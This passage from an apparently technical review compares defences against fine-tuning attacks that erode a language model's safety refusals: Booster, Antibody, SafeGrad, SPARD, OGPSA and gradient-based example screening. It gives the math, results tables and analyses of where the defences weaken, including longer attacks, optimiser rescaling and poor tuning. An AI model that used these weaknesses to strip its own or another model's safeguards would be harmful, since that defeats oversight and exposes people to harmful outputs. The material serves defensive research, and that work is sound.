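The gradient at 0.9 is 3.6, so the penalty's gradient is 4 − 3.6 = 0.4. This is exact because, with only one weight, a small change in the weight doesn't change the direction of the simulated step. With $\lambda = 5$ and a learning rate of 0.1, the penalty alone would move the weight from 1 to 0.8. A harmful step of the same length from there lowers the harmful loss from 1.28 to 0.98, a reduction of 0.30 instead of 0.38, and Booster is designed to make this reduction smaller.

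The harmful loss has also fallen, from 2 to 1.28. The gradient of a bowl-shaped loss is smallest at the minimum, so penalising the gradient's size moves the model towards the weights at which it complies with harmful requests. Only the refusal loss $f$ counteracts this.

Huang and colleagues observed something similar in Llama2-7B and called it a strange phenomenon. Ordinary refusal training raised the harmful loss from 1.58 to 3.92, while Booster raised it only to 1.74. At those losses, a typical token of a harmful answer has a probability of about 2% after ordinary training and 18% after Booster. Both models had learned their refusals almost perfectly. In a separate check on Gemma2-9B, the harmful score before any fine-tuning was 0.7 with Booster and 1.5 with ordinary training. One possible explanation is that a model can refuse as long as the opening words of a harmful answer are improbable,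 even if the rest would follow easily once it had begun.

### A flatter slope in every direction

Booster makes the harmful loss fairly flat in a region around the released model's weights. The user's optimiser can still move the weights in any direction, including straight down the harmful gradient, and the slope can steepen again once the weights leave that region.

During fine-tuning on data with 10% harmful examples, the Booster model started with a lower harmful loss than the undefended model, but its loss fell slowly. After 2,000 steps, the undefended model's harmful loss was clearly lower.

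The simulated step is short compared with the distance a user's training can cover. If the rank-32 LoRA used in these experiments covers three matrices in each of Llama2-7B's 32 layers, it has about 25 million trainable parameters, and one AdamW step at the fine-tuning learning rate of 0.00001 has a length of at most about 0.05. Booster's default step length, $\alpha = 0.1$, then equals two AdamW steps of that maximum length, while the standard fine-tuning run takes 2,000 steps.

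The optimiser also affects how much the flattening helps. In plain gradient descent, halving the harmful gradient cuts a harmful step's progress to a quarter, because the step is half as long and the slope is half as steep. AdamW rescales its steps, so on purely harmful data they stay about the same length and progress only halves. In a mixed dataset, the harmless examples mostly determine the rescaling, so the smaller harmful gradient has less influence on each step.

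### Results on Llama2-7B and other models

In the standard test, Huang and colleagues aligned Llama2-7B using 5,000 refusals and 5,000 harmful examples, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful and the rest from SST-2. The harmful score was 8.3 with Booster and 33.7 without it. When 20% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, the score was 25.5 with Booster and 61.7 without it. The next table shows results for different numbers of fine-tuning examples, with the harmful share kept at 10%.

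| Fine-tuning examples | Harmful score, undefended | Harmful score, Booster | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 13.6 | 3.8 | 85.4 | 92.7 |
| 1,000 | 33.7 | 8.3 | 93.1 | 93.2 |
| 1,500 | 63.9 | 20.1 | 92.6 | 94.0 |
| 2,000 | 74.0 | 33.6 | 94.6 | 94.2 |
| 2,500 | 75.3 | 50.9 | 92.3 | 94.6 |

With 2,000 examples, the Booster model was as harmful as the undefended model with 1,000. With 2,500, its harmfulness score was 50.9, which the undefended model would reach with about 1,300. Booster therefore roughly doubled the amount of training needed to reach a given level of harm in this experiment. This is useful protection against a careless user with a small dataset, but only a modest obstacle to someone who can keep training. Zloczower and colleagues later saw harmfulness rise in all 72 of their attacks on defended models.

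Booster didn't reduce accuracy on the user's task, and it improved accuracy when the fine-tuning data was scarce or clean. After fine-tuning on 1,000 clean examples, accuracy was 92.9% with Booster and 81.5% without. Huang and colleagues suspect that ordinary refusal training overfits, so that the model refuses even harmless questions until enough user data corrects it, and that Booster's penalty prevents some of this.

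On AGNews, which involves sorting news articles into four topics, Booster lowered the harmful score from 30.7 to 7.1. On GSM8K, the main comparison shows a drop from 14.8 to 6.4, but the appendix shows a drop from 23.2 to 9.5 at the same stated share of harmful data. The 14.8 matches the appendix's figure for 5% harmful data, so the main comparison may have used the wrong run. On AlpacaEval, Booster lowered the score only from 40.7 to 36.7. Fine-tuning there ran for 100 passes over 700 examples, or 7,000 steps, so the length of training may explain the weak result better than the type of task.

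The improvement carried over to newer models. On SST-2, Booster reduced the score from 64.3 to 11.2 for Gemma2-9B and from 25.5 to 1.6 for Qwen2-7B.

A provider that controls the fine-tuning can combine Booster with Lisa, an earlier method from the same group that alternates between the user's data and refusal examples during fine-tuning. On GSM8K with 2,000 examples, the harmful score was 38.5 with Booster, 9.8 with Lisa and 2.0 with both. Adding Lisa lowered accuracy from 21.3% to 16.1%, the same as with Lisa alone. The provider also has to run Lisa in every job, which removes part of Booster's economic advantage.

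### A rerun on separated data

*Antibody* reports overlap between the alignment, attack and evaluation data used in Booster and similar work, although Huang and colleagues describe their alignment and attack examples as separate. Overlap would make any defence look better, because the model would have seen some of the attack in advance. *Antibody* therefore retested Booster with three separate sets.

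Booster still worked fairly well with 20% harmful data. Averaged over three runs, it lowered Llama-2-7B's harmful score from 36.3 to 14.3 on SST-2, from 34.6 to 15.9 on AGNews and from 23.9 to 9.1 on GSM8K. AlpacaEval was again the exception, with a drop only from 39.5 to 36.9. Booster protected Qwen-2-7B very well, with harmful scores between 2 and 4 on the three shorter tasks. It protected Gemma-2-9B much less well, with scores of 28.5 on SST-2 and 22.1 on GSM8K.

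On GSM8K, protection again weakened with more data. The Booster model scored 1.6 after 500 examples, 9.1 after 1,000 and 31.8 after 1,500. The overlap therefore can't have caused that pattern.

### Cost and tuning

The two extra gradients make refusal training slower. In the original experiments, Booster increased training time from 0.54 to 1.86 hours and GPU memory use from 49.3 to 57.9 GB. In the rerun, it increased training time from 1.00 to 5.09 hours. Booster did not slow the fine-tuning that followed.

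Choosing $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ is harder. The penalty is approximately $\lambda\alpha\|\nabla h\|$, so for short simulated steps only the product $\lambda\alpha$ should matter. The table arranges the original SST-2 results by that product. Where it shows only one of the two values, the other is at its default.

| Setting | $\lambda\alpha$ | Harmful score | Fine-tune accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 0.1$ | 0.01 | 25.6 | 93.4 |
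| $\alpha = 0.01$ | 0.05 | 4.7 | 92.8 |
| Default ($\lambda = 5$, $\alpha = 0.1$) | 0.5 | 8.3 | 93.2 |
| $\lambda = 20$ | 2 | 5.2 | 93.5 |
| $\alpha = 0.5$ | 2.5 | 72.4 | 92.7 |
| $\lambda = 50$ | 5 | 23.4 | 93.6 |
| $\alpha = 1$ | 5 | 78.0 | 89.1 |
| $\lambda = 100$ | 10 | 77.2 | 93.6 |

Booster works over a wide range of products, from 0.05 to 2. But the two rows with a product of 5 differ greatly, at 23.4 and 78.0, so a long simulated step makes the result worse even when the product is the same. Huang and colleagues suggest that a long step makes training unstable and no longer resembles real fine-tuning. Another possible reason is that a longer step gives more weight to a term that rewards sharp curvature, the opposite of a flat region. To second order, the penalty is $\alpha\|\nabla h\|$ minus $\alpha^2/2$ times the curvature of the harmful loss along the step. Raising $\alpha$ from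 0.1 to 1 multiplies the first term by 10 and the second by 100.

A badly tuned Booster can be much worse than no defence. With $\lambda = 100$, the harmful score was 77.2, more than twice the undefended 33.7, while accuracy on the user's task was 93.6%, among the best in the table. Because a bad setting produces a high harmful score after fine-tuning but normal-looking accuracy, the provider has to attack its own model before release to detect the problem, preferably with more data than it expects from users.

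The number of harmful examples used in alignment matters in the same way. With 5, 10 or 20 examples, the harmful score was between 54 and 66, again worse than the undefended model. With 50 it was 5.1, and increasing the number to 5,000 improved it little further. Too few examples may fail because the model can flatten the harmful loss on them by learning to give the harmful answers, as began to happen in the one-weight example. The run with 5,000 examples scored 4.0 here but 8.3 in the main experiments, where the stated settings were the same, so differences of a few points between settings mean little.

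Fifty harmful examples may not be enough for a provider with a small alignment set. When *Antibody* cut both the refusals and the harmful examples from 4,972 to 1,000, Booster's score rose from 14.3 to 34.1 on SST-2, close to the 36.3 of an undefended model aligned on the full set. On GSM8K it rose from 9.1 to 43.5. The original test kept all the refusals and reduced only the harmful examples, and its data may have overlapped with the attack data. Either difference could explain why the results differ.

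Huang and colleagues acknowledge that tuning is also difficult because the best values of $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ differ between user tasks, and the provider has to fix them before it knows the tasks. They used one setting for all four tasks in their comparison.

### Antibody's adjustable penalty

Antibody keeps Booster's penalty but changes how strongly it applies. *Antibody* derives the penalty differently, from the sharpness of the harmful loss, which is the gap between the loss at the current weights and its lowest value within a small radius of them. Finding that lowest value would be slow, so the method approximates it by taking one step of fixed length down the harmful gradient. The result is the same drop in harmful loss that Booster penalises.

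The strength of the penalty then changes at every step. Writing $s$ for the penalty's gradient, the rule is

$$\lambda_t = \max\left(0,\; \xi - \frac{s \cdot \nabla f}{\|s\|^2}\right)$$

with $\xi = 5$ in the experiments. If the refusal gradient is at right angles to $s$, $\lambda_t$ is 5, the same as Booster's default. If the refusal step would make the harmful loss steeper, $\lambda_t$ rises to compensate. If the refusal step already flattens it enough, $\lambda_t$ falls to zero and the model takes an ordinary refusal step. Holding $\lambda_t$ constant gives Booster.

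Antibody also adds a third loss to the alignment stage, which trains the model to produce a generic refusal after the simulated harmful step has changed its weights. This loss mainly supports the second stage of the defence, which gives suspect examples less influence during the user's training.

Measurements of individual gradients confirm that Antibody's flatness penalty flattens the harmful loss at the point of release. Before fine-tuning began, harmful examples produced smaller gradients in the model aligned with this penalty than in one with ordinary refusal training. In the first model, harmful gradients were also smaller than harmless ones, whereas after ordinary training they were relatively large. However, *Antibody* acknowledges that even small harmful gradients can add up over many steps.

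The explanation of why this is safe is weaker. *Antibody* argues that minimising the refusal loss forces the harmful loss to stay high. In the original Booster experiments, the refusal loss fell almost to zero while the harmful loss stayed close to its value in the base model, so a low refusal loss doesn't guarantee a high harmful loss.

Evidence for the adjustable $\lambda_t$ is mixed. In one comparison, adding it to Booster lowered the harmful score on AGNews from 15.9 to 9.0. But in the step-by-step test of Antibody's components on GSM8K, alignment with the adjustable penalty alone scored 13.0, worse than the 9.1 for Booster with a constant $\lambda$ in the main comparison. Example weighting lowered Antibody's score to 4.4, and the extra refusal loss lowered it to 1.2.

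Without the weighting, the extra refusal loss has a limited effect. Adding this loss to Booster lowered the GSM8K score from 9.1 to 5.3 with 1,000 fine-tuning examples, but raised it from 44.5 to 48.5 with 2,500. Antibody's changes to alignment therefore don't solve Booster's main problem.

### OASIS and VaccineBooster

Another successor, *OASIS* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), changes the perturbation. Tang and colleagues argue that perturbations in existing alignment-stage defences often conflict with harmful gradients and can end up helping the model learn harmful features. OASIS removes the part of each perturbation that lies along the harmful gradient and concentrates training on layers it identifies as important for safety. Across four models and three tasks, Tang and colleagues report harmful scores about 60% lower than those of competing defences, with stable accuracy.

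OASIS's projection would reduce Booster's simulated step to zero, because that step points exactly along the harmful gradient. OASIS therefore has to perturb the model in other directions. It applies the projection during alignment and, like Booster, leaves the user's later training unrestricted.

VaccineBooster, from *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, combines Booster with Vaccine, an older defence. Vaccine shifts the outputs of the attention layers in the direction that most increases the refusal loss, then trains the model to refuse despite the shift. VaccineBooster adds Booster's penalty to the same update, so each step takes about four gradient passes.

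After fine-tuning on 500 harmful examples, the combined model averaged 0.315 on OpenAI's moderation tool, where lower is safer, and the model with only Booster's penalty averaged 0.401. However, the Booster-only model refused 50% of the test requests, while the combined model refused 20%. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* interprets this as a possible trade-off between safer content and more refusals.

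The test used ten requests, so those percentages represent five refusals versus two. A second run of the combined method with identical settings produced four refusals. The comparison also included no undefended model, and it set $\lambda$ to 0.001, whereas the original used 5. In the original tests, even $\lambda = 0.1$ left the harmful score at 25.6, so the "Booster" version here may have differed little from ordinary refusal training.

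Huang and colleagues had already tried the same combination on a larger scale, with 1,000 test requests and only 500 refusals for alignment. Averaged over five fine-tuning dataset sizes, the harmful score was 62.1 with Vaccine, 45.1 with Booster and 41.2 with both. With 2,500 fine-tuning examples, the harmful score with both was still 68.7.

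## Projecting the gradient during fine-tuning

Booster does not intervene once the user's fine-tuning starts. A provider that runs the training can also intervene at every step, as SafeGrad does, by comparing the gradient from the user's data with the alignment gradient and removing the part that works against safety. This operation comes from multi-task learning, where one model learns several tasks at once and a step that helps one task can hurt another. Yu and colleagues proposed gradient surgery in 2020 to address this problem. Their method alters the gradient of every task that conflicts with another, while SafeGrad alters only the user's.

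### One step of SafeGrad

Write $u$ for the user's gradient and $a$ for the alignment gradient. At each training step, SafeGrad:

1. computes $u$ on a batch of the user's data
2. computes $a$ on a batch of trusted safety examples
3. checks whether the dot product $u \cdot a$ is negative and, if so, projects $u$ away from $a$
4. adds $\rho$ times the alignment gradient and passes the sum to the optimiser

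The last two operations are

$$u' = u - \frac{u \cdot a}{\|a\|^2}\, a, \qquad g_{\text{final}} = u' + \rho\, a$$

A negative dot product means a short step on the user's batch would raise the alignment loss. If the dot product is zero or positive, SafeGrad leaves $u$ unchanged, so it keeps any part of the user's gradient that helps safety.

Suppose the user's gradient is (1, −2) and the alignment gradient is (1, 1). Their dot product is −1, so they conflict. The squared length of the alignment gradient is 2, so the formula adds half of the alignment gradient to the user's gradient, giving (1.5, −1.5), which is at right angles to (1, 1). With the default $\rho = 1$, the final gradient is (2.5, −0.5). A plain step with learning rate $\eta$ lowers the alignment loss by about $2\eta$, whereas a step on the user's gradient alone would raise it by about $\eta$. The user's own loss falls by about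 $3.5\eta$ instead of $5\eta$.

By default, SafeGrad doesn't compute $a$ from stored refusals. It runs each safety prompt through the model in training and through a frozen copy of the original model, then penalises the difference between their probabilities for the next token. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_0 \,\|\, P) = \sum_v P_0(v) \ln \frac{P_0(v)}{P(v)}$$

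where $P_0$ is the frozen model's distribution, $P$ is the current one and $v$ runs over the possible tokens. If the original model gives a probability of 0.9 to a word that opens a refusal and 0.1 to a word that opens a harmful answer, and fine-tuning has moved both to 0.5, the penalty is 0.37.

The gradient of this loss with respect to the model's output scores is $P - P_0$. Before any training the two models are identical, so the alignment gradient is zero, the test detects no conflict and the user's first step is left unchanged. That hardly matters for one step in a thousand, but the same property affects later steps. After a first plain step the weights have moved by $-\eta u$, and the alignment gradient is approximately $-\eta F u$, where $F$ is a matrix that measures how strongly each movement changes the probabilities on the safety prompts. If the next batch gives the same $u$, the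 dot product is $-\eta\, u \cdot F u$, which can't be positive. Data that keeps pushing the weights in the same direction will therefore tend to conflict with the KL gradient even if it is harmless, since the KL version resists any change to the original model's behaviour on the safety prompts.

### Results as the harmful share rises

In its main test, *SafeGrad* fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B, an open Google model, for ten passes over 1,000 examples, mostly from SST-2, and used 100 safety examples for the defence. Llama Guard, a moderation model from Meta, evaluated the answers. The table gives harmful scores for SafeGrad, Lisa and SafeInstr, an older method that mixes safety examples into the user's data.

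| Harmful share of the data | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 34.9 | 51.0 | 53.0 | 54.1 | 53.8 |
| Lisa | 13.1 | 26.8 | 36.5 | 43.3 | 44.5 |
| SafeInstr | 3.1 | 16.7 | 24.2 | 32.7 | 37.5 |
| SafeGrad | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.2 |

SafeGrad's score barely changed, while the other two defences lost most of their effect. Its accuracy on SST-2 was less than one point below the undefended model's at every share. Averaged over the same five shares, the harmful score was 2.9 for Llama-3-8B and 5.8 for Qwen2.5-7B. On GSM8K, SafeGrad raised accuracy from 60.0% to 66.2%, possibly because the KL loss kept the model closer to the original model, which was already good at maths.

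The attack and safety examples both came from an enriched version of BeaverTails, so this provider, like the one in the Booster experiments, had accurately anticipated the kind of data the attacker would upload.

### How much the projection removes

*SafeGrad* also reports the cosine similarity between the user's gradient $u$ and the alignment gradient. Projection removes a component of length $\|u\| \cdot |\cos|$, so the removed share of the squared norm of $u$ is $\cos^2$.

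| Harmful share of the data | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.16 |
| Share of the squared gradient removed | none | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

In the two-weight example, the cosine was −0.32 and the projection removed 10% of the gradient's squared length. In the real model, it removes under 3% even when all the data is harmful. The conflict is still larger than chance would produce, since two random arrows in a space of a million dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.001. But when all the data is harmful, the user's gradient is the harmful gradient, and after losing 2.6% of its squared length it still lowers the harmful loss by 97.4% as much per plain step. The projection alone therefore does almost nothing to slow the learning of harmful answers. For short steps, though, it can stop that learning from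 making refusals less likely. This could be enough in practice, because a model can know how to write a harmful answer and still open with a refusal.

The result for the default 10% mixtures is harder to explain. Interpolating between the first two columns gives a cosine of about −0.01, so the gradients barely conflict in the average batch, yet SafeGrad lowered the harmful score from 51.0 to 3.9.

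These cosines are averages, so individual batches may conflict more. They can't have been measured with the KL gradient at the starting weights, where it is zero and has no direction, so they come either from the ordinary refusal loss or from a later point in training.

### Removal or addition

The projection isn't SafeGrad's only way of protecting refusals, because the method also adds the alignment gradient itself. When the two gradients conflict, its final gradient can be rewritten as

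$$g_{\text{final}} = u + \left(\rho + \frac{|u \cdot a|}{\|a\|^2}\right) a$$

So removing the conflict also amounts to adding a multiple of the alignment gradient. In the example, the removal contributes a multiple of 0.5 and the separate addition contributes 1. SafeGrad is in effect a weighted sum of the two gradients, with more weight on safety when they conflict. Antibody's adjustable penalty has the same form.

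The removal contributes more than the addition only if $\|u\| \cdot |\cos|$ is greater than $\rho\|a\|$. With a cosine of −0.16 and $\rho = 1$, the user's gradient has to be more than six times as long as the alignment gradient. Under the same condition, a plain weighted sum without projection would increase the alignment loss. The condition is likely to hold early in training, when the KL gradient is close to zero, and less likely to hold once the model has drifted and the KL gradient has grown.

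Two runs would show how much the projection and the KL gradient each contribute to the defence: one with the projection and $\rho = 0$, and one with the KL gradient added and no projection. *SafeGrad* includes neither run, so there are only three pieces of indirect evidence.

Raising $\rho$ from 0.5 to 100 lowered the harmful score only from 4.4 to 3.4 and accuracy only from 93.9% to 92.8%. If the addition weighted by $\rho$ accounted for all of the defence's effect, a 200-fold change in that weight might be expected to matter more. However, a score of 4.4 may already be close to the minimum. AdamW also cancels any overall change in gradient size, so a very large $\rho$ has less effect than its value suggests.

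Changing the alignment loss mattered far more. With ten safety examples, SafeGrad scored 4.6 using the KL loss and 31.5 using the ordinary loss on refusals. With 100 examples and 20% harmful data, the scores were 4.4 and 11.7. The projection formula was the same throughout, so projection protects poorly when the alignment gradient is poor. These results don't show whether removal or addition accounts for the difference, because changing the loss changes both the direction SafeGrad removes and the gradient it adds.

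The comparison with SafeInstr does not isolate the effect of SafeGrad's projection. SafeInstr trains on safety examples without projection, and it scored 37.5 compared with SafeGrad's 4.2. But it mixed 100 safety examples into 1,000 others, so they made up about a tenth of an average batch, while SafeGrad gives the alignment gradient the same weight as the user's. SafeInstr also uses the ordinary refusal loss. Its poor result shows that a small amount of refusal training is not enough, but leaves open whether refusal training with equal weight would need the projection.

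### SPARD: correcting the weights after the step

A method with no removal at all gives better evidence. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SPARD*, let the user's step go ahead in full, then measure the loss $\ell$ on a safety example at the new weights $w^+$. If $\ell$ is below a threshold $\tau$, they do nothing. Otherwise they move the weights back towards safety:

$$w = w^+ - \min\left(\frac{\ell - \tau}{\|a\|^2},\; \eta_{\text{safe}}\right) a$$

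Here $a$ is the gradient of the safety loss at $w^+$. Multiplying $a$ by the fraction gives the shortest correction that, when subtracted from the weights, would bring the loss back to the threshold if the loss were linear in the weights. If $\ell = 0.5$, $\tau = 0.2$ and $a = (1, 1)$, the fraction is 0.3 / 2 = 0.15, and subtracting (0.15, 0.15) from the weights lowers the loss by about 0.3. In the experiments, $\tau$ is 0.2, at which a typical token of the refusal has a probability of about 82%.

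Chen and colleagues call this a projection because it moves the weights to the nearest point of a region they treat as safe. It isn't strictly gradient projection, because SPARD never alters the user's gradient.

The cap $\eta_{\text{safe}}$ stops a single correction from being too large. It equalled the learning rate, 0.00005, which is so small that with a loss 0.1 above the threshold, the cap applies unless the safety gradient is longer than about 45. When the cap applies, the correction is an ordinary training step on a refusal, taken only when the loss exceeds the threshold. Removing the cap made the models safer but cut GSM8K accuracy from 85.8% to 81.9%, so the cap did limit corrections in practice.

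In the main test, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two models on maths problems mixed with harmful examples, one for every ten problems. They counted an attack as successful if GPT-4o-mini rated the model's answer above 2 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5. They repeated the test with harmful examples from four collections, and the table shows the averages.

| | Qwen2.5-7B, attack success | Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy | Llama-3.2-3B, attack success | Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy |
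|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 19.0% | 77.7% | 30.6% | 62.3% |
| Undefended | 87.9% | 86.8% | 91.4% | 72.3% |
| Lisa | 19.1% | 78.5% | 24.2% | 65.0% |
| SafeGrad | 30.2% | 85.7% | 71.8% | 64.3% |
| SPARD | 9.5% | 85.8% | 12.1% | 71.2% |

SPARD left both models safer than they were before fine-tuning. Preserving existing refusals can't make a model safer than it was, so the corrections must partly be training the models to refuse more.

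SafeGrad did much worse here than in its own tests. On one of the four collections, 98.4% of attacks on Llama-3.2-3B succeeded with SafeGrad, compared with 99.8% with no defence. The learning rate was five times as high as in SafeGrad's own experiments, and longer steps make a projection based on the local slope less accurate. But a competing group ran this comparison and may have tuned its own method more carefully. SafeGrad did better in two other tests. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, attack success on Qwen2.5-7B was 20.6% with SafeGrad, 14.5% with SPARD and 40.3% with neither. When Chen and colleagues trained all the weights of SmolLM2-1.7B instead of a LoRA addition, the figures were 23.2%, 17.4% and 74.0%, respectively.

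SPARD also selects safety examples that resemble the user's data but differ from one another, in a set 3% the size of that data. On Qwen2.5-7B, average attack success was 9.5% with this selection, 15.9% with randomly chosen refusals, and 16.5% with the refusals most similar to the user's data. Even with random refusals, SPARD did better than SafeGrad, so a defence can work well by adding refusal training without removing anything from the user's gradient.

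The design of the test probably helps the selection step. The pool of refusals came from the same four collections as the attacks, and SPARD measures similarity to everything the user uploads, including the harmful examples, so it can pick refusals of the same requests that the attacker used. A real provider can also search for refusals similar to a customer's data, but will seldom have such close matches.

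### More than one direction

SafeGrad tests for conflict with a single averaged gradient, so it can miss a conflict with an individual refusal. Suppose a refusal about malware has the gradient (1, 0) and a refusal about fraud has the gradient (0, 1), so their average is (0.5, 0.5). A user's gradient of (2, −1) has a dot product of 0.5 with the average, so SafeGrad leaves it unchanged, but a training step using it makes the fraud refusal less likely. Checking the two directions separately would reveal the conflict, and removing only the conflicting part would leave (2, 0).

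SPF uses a subspace of safety directions instead of a single average. Zhang and colleagues report that it maintained performance on the user's task and recovered nearly all of the original model's safety, even when the fine-tuning data was adversarial. It also withstood long fine-tuning runs and jailbreak attacks, which use specially written prompts to get past refusals. They prove that training under SPF still converges on the user's task while the loss of safety stays within a bound. The usefulness of this guarantee depends on how well the subspace is estimated, because the method doesn't control harm that the subspace misses.

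The same operation can protect a model's abilities from its safety training. Developers often find that refusal training makes a model slightly worse at other things, a cost known as the alignment tax. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, treat this as forgetting and reverse the roles of the two gradients. Their method, OGPSA, computes one gradient on examples of helpful answers and another on examples of truthful ones, and removes from each safety gradient $g$ the part that lies in their span:

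$$\tilde g = g - U U^\top g$$

The columns of $U$ are orthogonal unit vectors that span the protected subspace. OGPSA has no conflict test, so it blocks movement both ways along each of these vectors.

OGPSA adds nothing back, so its results show the effect of removal alone, which SafeGrad's experiments can't. Ordinary supervised safety training lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 64.3 to 57.3, but with OGPSA the score fell only to 63.0. The safety gain was slightly smaller with OGPSA, with a score of 87.4 instead of 90.5 on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests. Blocking just two directions in a model with 7 billion weights therefore preserved most of its ability to follow instructions. Since such a small projection can matter, it is harder to dismiss SafeGrad's for removing under 3%.

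OGPSA needed up-to-date directions to preserve accuracy. In a second kind of safety training, based on preferences between answers, accuracy on the factual questions of SimpleQA fell from 3.3% to 1.6% without OGPSA. With OGPSA, it was 3.4% when Sun and colleagues recomputed the subspace every five steps, but 1.5% when they computed it only once, at the start. SafeGrad avoids this problem by recomputing its alignment gradient at every step, which takes more computation.

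### How Adam can restore the conflict

SafeGrad and SPARD both state their rules as plain gradient descent, but their experiments use AdamW, a variant of the optimiser Adam. Adam and AdamW rescale each entry of the gradient separately, which can undo the projection.

In the two-weight example, suppose the first weight has recently had gradients ten times as large as the second. Adam divides each entry by its recent size, so it scales the two entries by 0.1 and 1, up to a common factor. The projected gradient (1.5, −1.5) becomes (0.15, −1.5), and its dot product with the alignment gradient (1, 1) is −1.35. The two conflict again, though somewhat less than without projection, where the dot product after the same scaling would be −1.9. Adding the alignment gradient to the projected gradient doesn't fully solve the problem either. The sum (2.5, −0.5) becomes (0.25, −0.5), with a dot product of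 −0.25, so a step that should have lowered the alignment loss raises it.

Momentum is a second source of error. Adam moves the weights along an average of recent gradients. SafeGrad made each of these gradients orthogonal to the alignment gradient at an earlier step, on a different batch, so their average may not be orthogonal to the current alignment gradient. Even under plain gradient descent, initial orthogonality doesn't last because the loss surface curves, as *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues.

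*SafeGrad* plots the cosine between the two gradients during training and finds that it is exactly zero after surgery. The plot shows the gradient before AdamW rescales it, and there is no matching plot for the actual weight updates. The low harmful scores may mean that the conflict that AdamW's rescaling restores is small in practice, or that the added alignment gradient makes up for it.

One solution is to project last. Adam's step for the original user gradient in the example is proportional to (0.1, −2), and projecting that away from (1, 1) gives (1.05, −1.05), which is orthogonal whatever the scaling was. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, use this order in a different setting, where a model learns from its own judgements of its own answers. They wanted to stop training from corrupting the model's ability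 to judge. They compute the gradients of its verdicts on 16 example answers, let Adam produce a step $\Delta$, and then remove half of the part of $\Delta$ in the span $Q$ of those gradients:

$$\Delta' = \Delta - 0.5\, Q Q^\top \Delta$$

Under an attack that reordered the training questions, the share of good answers from Llama-3.1-8B fell from 89.9% to 74.5% without the defence and to 85.2% with it. As a control, Zhu and colleagues projected away from random directions and rescaled each step to the length that the real projection would have given. The share was then 79.9%, so random directions gave about half of the benefit, probably because the steps were shorter. SafeGrad's experiments lack such a control. Zhu and colleagues didn't compare projecting before Adam with projecting after it, so the size of SafeGrad's error is still unmeasured.

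Their analysis of what the projection removed also supports SafeGrad's conflict test. During the attack, 76% of the squared length of the removed part would have made the model a worse judge, and 15% would have made it a better one. In clean training, the figures were 40% and 45%, so a projection that ignores the sign of a movement also removes useful learning.

*AdamO* (2026) describes another advantage of keeping a correction outside Adam, for offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns from a fixed record of past decisions. A correction that passes through Adam enters its running estimates and distorts later steps on the main task. For example, if a weight's gradient is usually about 1 and a single correction of 100 arrives, Adam with its standard settings shrinks that weight's steps to about 30% of their normal size, and after a thousand steps they are still below half. SafeGrad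 sends the user's gradient and the alignment gradient through the same AdamW estimates, so a burst of conflict between them could slow the user's training long after the conflict ends.

A provider can also avoid the issue by building the projector into the LoRA addition, so that the restriction holds whatever the optimiser computes. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach.

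### Cost and control of training

SafeGrad needs a second forward and backward pass at every step, and the KL loss needs a further forward pass through the frozen model. For a 1,000-step job, GPU memory multiplied by hours was 7.3 without a defence, 14.4 with SafeGrad and the ordinary refusal loss, 27.7 with SafeGrad and the KL loss, and 18.3 with Lisa. Chen and colleagues measured only time and found that SafeGrad added 54% to a job of about four hours, while SPARD added 8%. SPARD adds less time because it checks one safety example per step and computes a gradient only if the loss is above the threshold.

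A provider could probably speed up the KL version by computing the frozen model's probabilities on 100 fixed safety examples only once. The projection itself takes little arithmetic, but it requires memory for a second gradient. This is negligible for a LoRA addition and about 14 GB for all the weights of a 7-billion-weight model at 16-bit precision. Protecting more directions takes more memory. The 16 directions in Zhu and colleagues' defence added only 2.4% to the running time but about 13 GB of RAM and 4 GB of GPU memory.

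Unlike Booster's, this overhead recurs with every customer's job. The provider also has to control the whole training step, including the optimiser, because customers who could choose how to rescale the projected gradients could reintroduce the directions that projection removed, as Adam does by accident. Like any defence that acts during the user's training, projection offers no protection once the weights are public. OGPSA instead acts during the developer's own safety training, so its effect stays in the published weights, but it protects the model's abilities and does nothing to preserve its refusals.

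## Screening training examples by their gradients

SafeGrad compares the alignment gradient with the gradient of a whole batch, which may mix harmful and harmless examples. A provider can instead compare the alignment gradient with each example's gradient, then drop or down-weight the examples that would weaken refusals.

### The influence of one example

Suppose the provider takes one plain training step on a single example $z$, whose gradient is $g(z)$. If $a$ is the alignment gradient, the alignment loss changes by about

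$$-\eta\; g(z) \cdot a$$

The dot product $g(z) \cdot a$ is the example's influence score, and a negative score means that training on the example makes refusals less likely. Take an alignment gradient of (1, 1) and a batch of three items:

| Training item | Gradient | Influence score | Alignment loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problem | (2, −1) | 1 | falls by $\eta$ |
| List of travel tips | (1, −2) | −1 | rises by $\eta$ |
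| Harmful answer | (−3, 1) | −2 | rises by $2\eta$ |

The average gradient is (0, −0.67), so a step on the whole batch raises the alignment loss by about $0.67\eta$. Without the harmful answer, the average is (1.5, −1.5), which is at right angles to the alignment gradient, so a step leaves the alignment loss unchanged. A stricter provider who dropped every item with a negative score would also remove the travel tips.

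Projecting the average gradient of all three items gives (0.33, −0.33). This also leaves the alignment loss unchanged, but it is less than a quarter as long as (1.5, −1.5). Projection removes only the part of the harmful answer's gradient that conflicts with safety. The remainder, (−2, 2), stays in the average and here partly cancels the contribution of the two harmless items.

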